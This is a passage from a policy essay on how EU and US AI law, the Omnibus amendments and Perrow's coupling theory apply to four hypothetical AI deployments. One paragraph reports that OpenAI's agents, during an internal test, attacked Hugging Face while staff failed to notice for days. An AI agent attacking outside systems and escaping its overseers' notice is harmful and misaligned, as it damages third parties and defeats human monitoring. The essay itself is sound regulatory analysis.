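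Whether a use is on the list depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The high-risk category therefore depends on how the provider presents the system, which is closer to a deployment's intended position on the chart than to its actual one.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission's guidelines are not binding and are still a draft. The consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, and the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.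 Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes the guidelines as a likely benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act.

The Omnibus also added codes that sort AI by technology, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as agents. Assessment bodies use the codes to state which kinds of system they are competent to assess. The codes do not affect whether a system is high-risk.

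### How a customer becomes the provider

Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a formal declaration that the system complies. If a company only uses a system, its main duty is to manage how its staff use it. The freight company is both a provider and a user, because its own engineers wrote the refund software.

Suppose the law firm buys a finished chat assistant and uses it to rank job applicants, which is a listed use. Who counts as the provider depends on how the supplier sold the assistant. If the supplier's contracts and advertising consistently excluded such uses, the assistant was not high-risk until the firm changed its purpose, and the firm becomes the provider under Article 25 of the Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that a company can also become a provider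 by creating an agent to sift CVs.

If the supplier instead advertised the assistant as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission's draft treats high-risk uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. The assistant is then high-risk from the start, and the supplier is its provider. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not change this if the supplier's advertising promotes them.

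By contrast, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user defines the intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with a multi-purpose tool. This is consistent with the Commission's draft if the supplier has excluded high-risk uses, but conflicts with it otherwise. Under the draft, a firm that uses the tool only to draft letters could still be using a high-risk system because of how the supplier's brochure describes it.

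When a company takes over the original provider's role, the Omnibus also requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The rule exempts an original provider that clearly said its system must not become high-risk, so a firm that ignores this warning takes on the provider's duties with very little information. Another paragraph of the same article requires a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system, and courts may have to decide how the two rules interact.

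### The four deployments under the Act

Suppose the law firm, the travel company, the freight company and the research company all operate in the EU, and their shared model is above the 10²⁵ threshold. The model's supplier then has the systemic-risk duties, whatever the four companies do. If the supplier has also consistently excluded high-risk uses, none of the four deployments is high-risk, although their positions on the chart range from linear and loose to complex and tight.

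For each deployment, the table lists one change that would make it high-risk and another that would move it on the chart without affecting its legal category.

| Deployment | Would make it high-risk | Would only move it on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | The firm uses it to rank job applicants | Solicitors stop reading the letters |
| Coding agent | The company uses it to score its engineers' performance | Engineers can restore code and bookings within a minute |
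| Refund agent | The company uses it to judge customers' creditworthiness | The bank switches to instant payment |
| 300 agents | A public authority uses them to judge claims for benefits | A person reads every result before anyone uses it |

Some lesser rules do distinguish between the deployments. The freight company has to make sure customers know that an AI is answering them. The research company's agents might be outside the Act if the company built them solely for scientific research, even though they have the most complex interactions of the four.

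The list of uses is a rough guide to what people could lose, which Perrow's two axes don't measure, so lawmakers should not replace the list with his chart. A tool that ranks job applicants may be linear and loosely coupled, especially if a manager waits a week before reading its ranking, but it can still reject people unfairly without a system accident. A law based only on the chart would be stricter about the travel company's website than about the hiring tool.

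### Where slack and side effects matter

Coupling affects the high-risk category in a few places. When the Commission considers adding a use to the list, Article 7 requires it to take into account whether a person could override the system and how easily people could reverse the outcome. Both factors concern slack, but the Commission assesses them for a whole type of use, so a company can't get its own system off the list by showing that it has plenty of slack.

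The European Commission writes in its draft that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and so has no effect on whether a use is on the list. This is a sensible precaution, since reviewers can become complacent. A provider can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting university applications by level of study. Human involvement may then help to show that the task is narrow.

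The EU's data protection law, by contrast, restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Dropping the clerk's approval could therefore change how the law applies to the freight company, though a 50-dollar refund may be too small to count as a significant effect.

Backups also matter in deciding whether AI is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The Commission's draft tells assessors to consider whether another system could prevent the harm. It excludes a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of the tool. An available substitute is one of Perrow's signs of loose coupling, but a backup may exist and still fail, as at Three Mile Island.

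The draft is less consistent with Perrow on complex interactions. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead grid operators and companies that trade electricity, and that this could disrupt supply. It still puts the system outside the high-risk category because it finds no "direct link" between the system and the harm.

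A system accident often happens through indirect links like these. The forecast, the traders' reactions and the operators' plans could each be reasonable and still combine badly. The Commission has a practical reason to require a direct link, since almost any software could contribute to a power cut through a long enough chain of events. But the requirement tends to exclude the accidents that Perrow's theory is about. The Omnibus may allow a different reading, because it counts any component whose failure endangers health and safety as a safety component, without using the word "direct".

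Under the draft, interactions do affect where a system's boundary lies. If several AI systems, including linked agents, together influence a decision about a person in a listed use, assessors must treat them as one system. The research company could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing a judgement about benefits among 300 agents that each did something harmless. Complexity therefore affects what assessors examine, but the purpose still determines the category.

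The legal categories are far from Perrow's chart. Nuclear plants are his standard example of a complex and tightly coupled system, but the draft excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production from the critical-infrastructure category. It excludes them because separate treaties and laws cover nuclear safety, which doesn't mean the Commission thinks they are safe.

### Laws about the developer

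Some American state laws, such as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, place their duties on the company that trains the model. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to those with revenue above 500 million dollars a year. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. None of the four companies trained the model, so these laws would treat all four deployments alike.

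The RAISE Act still bases coverage partly on models, since it covers only developers that have trained a large enough one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the company instead, for example on its yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that thresholds for individual models are a poor guide to risk, and that rules for each use would burden many ordinary businesses while missing dangers that arise inside a developer before it sells anything.

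The attack on Hugging Face supports the last point, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test inside the company and no customer had chosen a use for them. A rule about the company could cover its sandboxes, its monitoring and the staff who failed to notice the attack for days. On Perrow's chart, this would mean giving the developer a position as an integrated system, as he did with universities.

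The EU's rules for models also cover, to some extent, how a company organizes itself. Suppliers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires them to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns those risks, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. The code also requires them to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

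Regulating developers is relatively easy because there are few of them, and they know more than anyone else about how they train and test their models. But even a well-run developer can't tell whether a freight company's bank pays out at midnight or within seconds.

### What Perrow's remedies would mean

Perrow proposed abandoning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back or redesigning them. If regulators applied these remedies to AI, the practical result would depend on what they thought had the dangerous position. For the refund agent, the options would look like this:

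| Remedy | Applied to the model | Applied to the deployment | Applied to the integrated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon | The supplier withdraws the model from everyone | No company may let an agent pay refunds | One freight company has to stop |
| Scale back | Only approved customers can use the model | Agents may pay no more than 20 dollars | The company may pay only as many refunds a day as its clerks can check |
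| Redesign | The supplier trains the model to ask before it pays | The scaffold holds every refund for four hours | The bank returns to midnight processing and a clerk checks the total every hour |

### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawing the model would stop the coding agent and the refund agent, but also the law firm's drafting assistant, which is loosely coupled and does little harm when it fails. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was just as indiscriminate.

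Withdrawing the model might not remove the hazard. The second freight company could connect another supplier's model to the same payment service, and its refunds would still become final within seconds. To remove tight coupling by withdrawing models, a regulator would have to withdraw every model good enough for the job. Withdrawal also works only while the supplier controls access. If companies have downloaded the weights, a regulator can forbid use of the copies but can't easily find them all.

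Withdrawal makes more sense when the danger is the same in every deployment, such as a serious fault that no scaffold can contain. The supplier is then in the best position to find the fault and can remove it everywhere at once. This is a reason to act on the model, but it doesn't require giving the model a position on the chart.

### Banning a use

A ban on one use leaves the model available for others. The Omnibus contains such a ban, which applies from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce these images. It also may not sell one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without major technical changes, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. A company or person using a system breaks the ban only by using it to produce such images.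 The European Parliament and Council state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capabilities.

Forbidding a use is much less disruptive than withdrawing every model that can generate images, but it is easier to evade, because a company can describe the use as something else or divide it among several products. That is why the Commission's draft on high-risk systems does not rely on the terms of service alone and treats linked systems as one.

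A ban defined by purpose is too crude for hazards that come from coupling. Forbidding agents to pay refunds would stop both freight companies, even though the first company's bank leaves hours to correct a mistake. A more precise rule would forbid an agent to make any payment that becomes final before the company could notice and stop an error. But to check compliance, an inspector would need to know how the bank works and how often a clerk checks the total, which the companies' product descriptions would not show.

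### Inspecting each site

Giving each integrated system its own position on the chart would produce the most accurate judgement and require the most work. If a model has 10,000 business customers and each inspection takes two days, inspecting every customer once a year would take 20,000 days, or about 91 inspectors working 220 days each. Hiring that many inspectors is affordable for one model, but thousands of small companies would probably learn only that their drafting assistants are harmless.

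A yearly visit would also miss most changes. The freight company's bank could switch to instant payment the week after a visit, and solicitors may read letters more carefully while an inspector is watching. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses this by keeping resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. This is reasonable for a few dozen sites that could each cause a disaster, but not for refund desks.

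It would be cheaper to choose which sites to inspect based on their agents' purpose and permissions. Companies whose agents only draft text could be exempt. A company whose agents take actions that it can't reverse would have to measure how long it needs to notice an error and how long it has before the harm is final. Inspectors could then visit a sample of these companies without warning and plant a harmless error to check the figures. Some companies would report false figures, but it is harder to cheat on this test than on a review of written procedures.

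### Faults shared by many sites

Even perfect inspections of individual sites would miss the danger of a fault that the sites share, and dividing the work between regulators could make such a fault harder to see. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems that the same corporate group builds on them, while national authorities supervise most systems that other companies build. A fault in the model could therefore appear to each national authority as a few unrelated complaints. The Act requires the supplier to give information about the model to companies that build on it. But for systems outside the high-risk category, it doesn't require those companies to tell the supplier how much they depend on the model or how quickly its mistakes become final.

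European financial law already addresses part of this. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors use these registers to identify suppliers that are critical to the whole sector, based partly on how many firms rely on a supplier and how easily they could replace it. They can inspect those suppliers directly. A similar register for AI would have to record which model each product uses, and supervisors would need to treat two models as poor substitutes if they tend to make the same mistakes.
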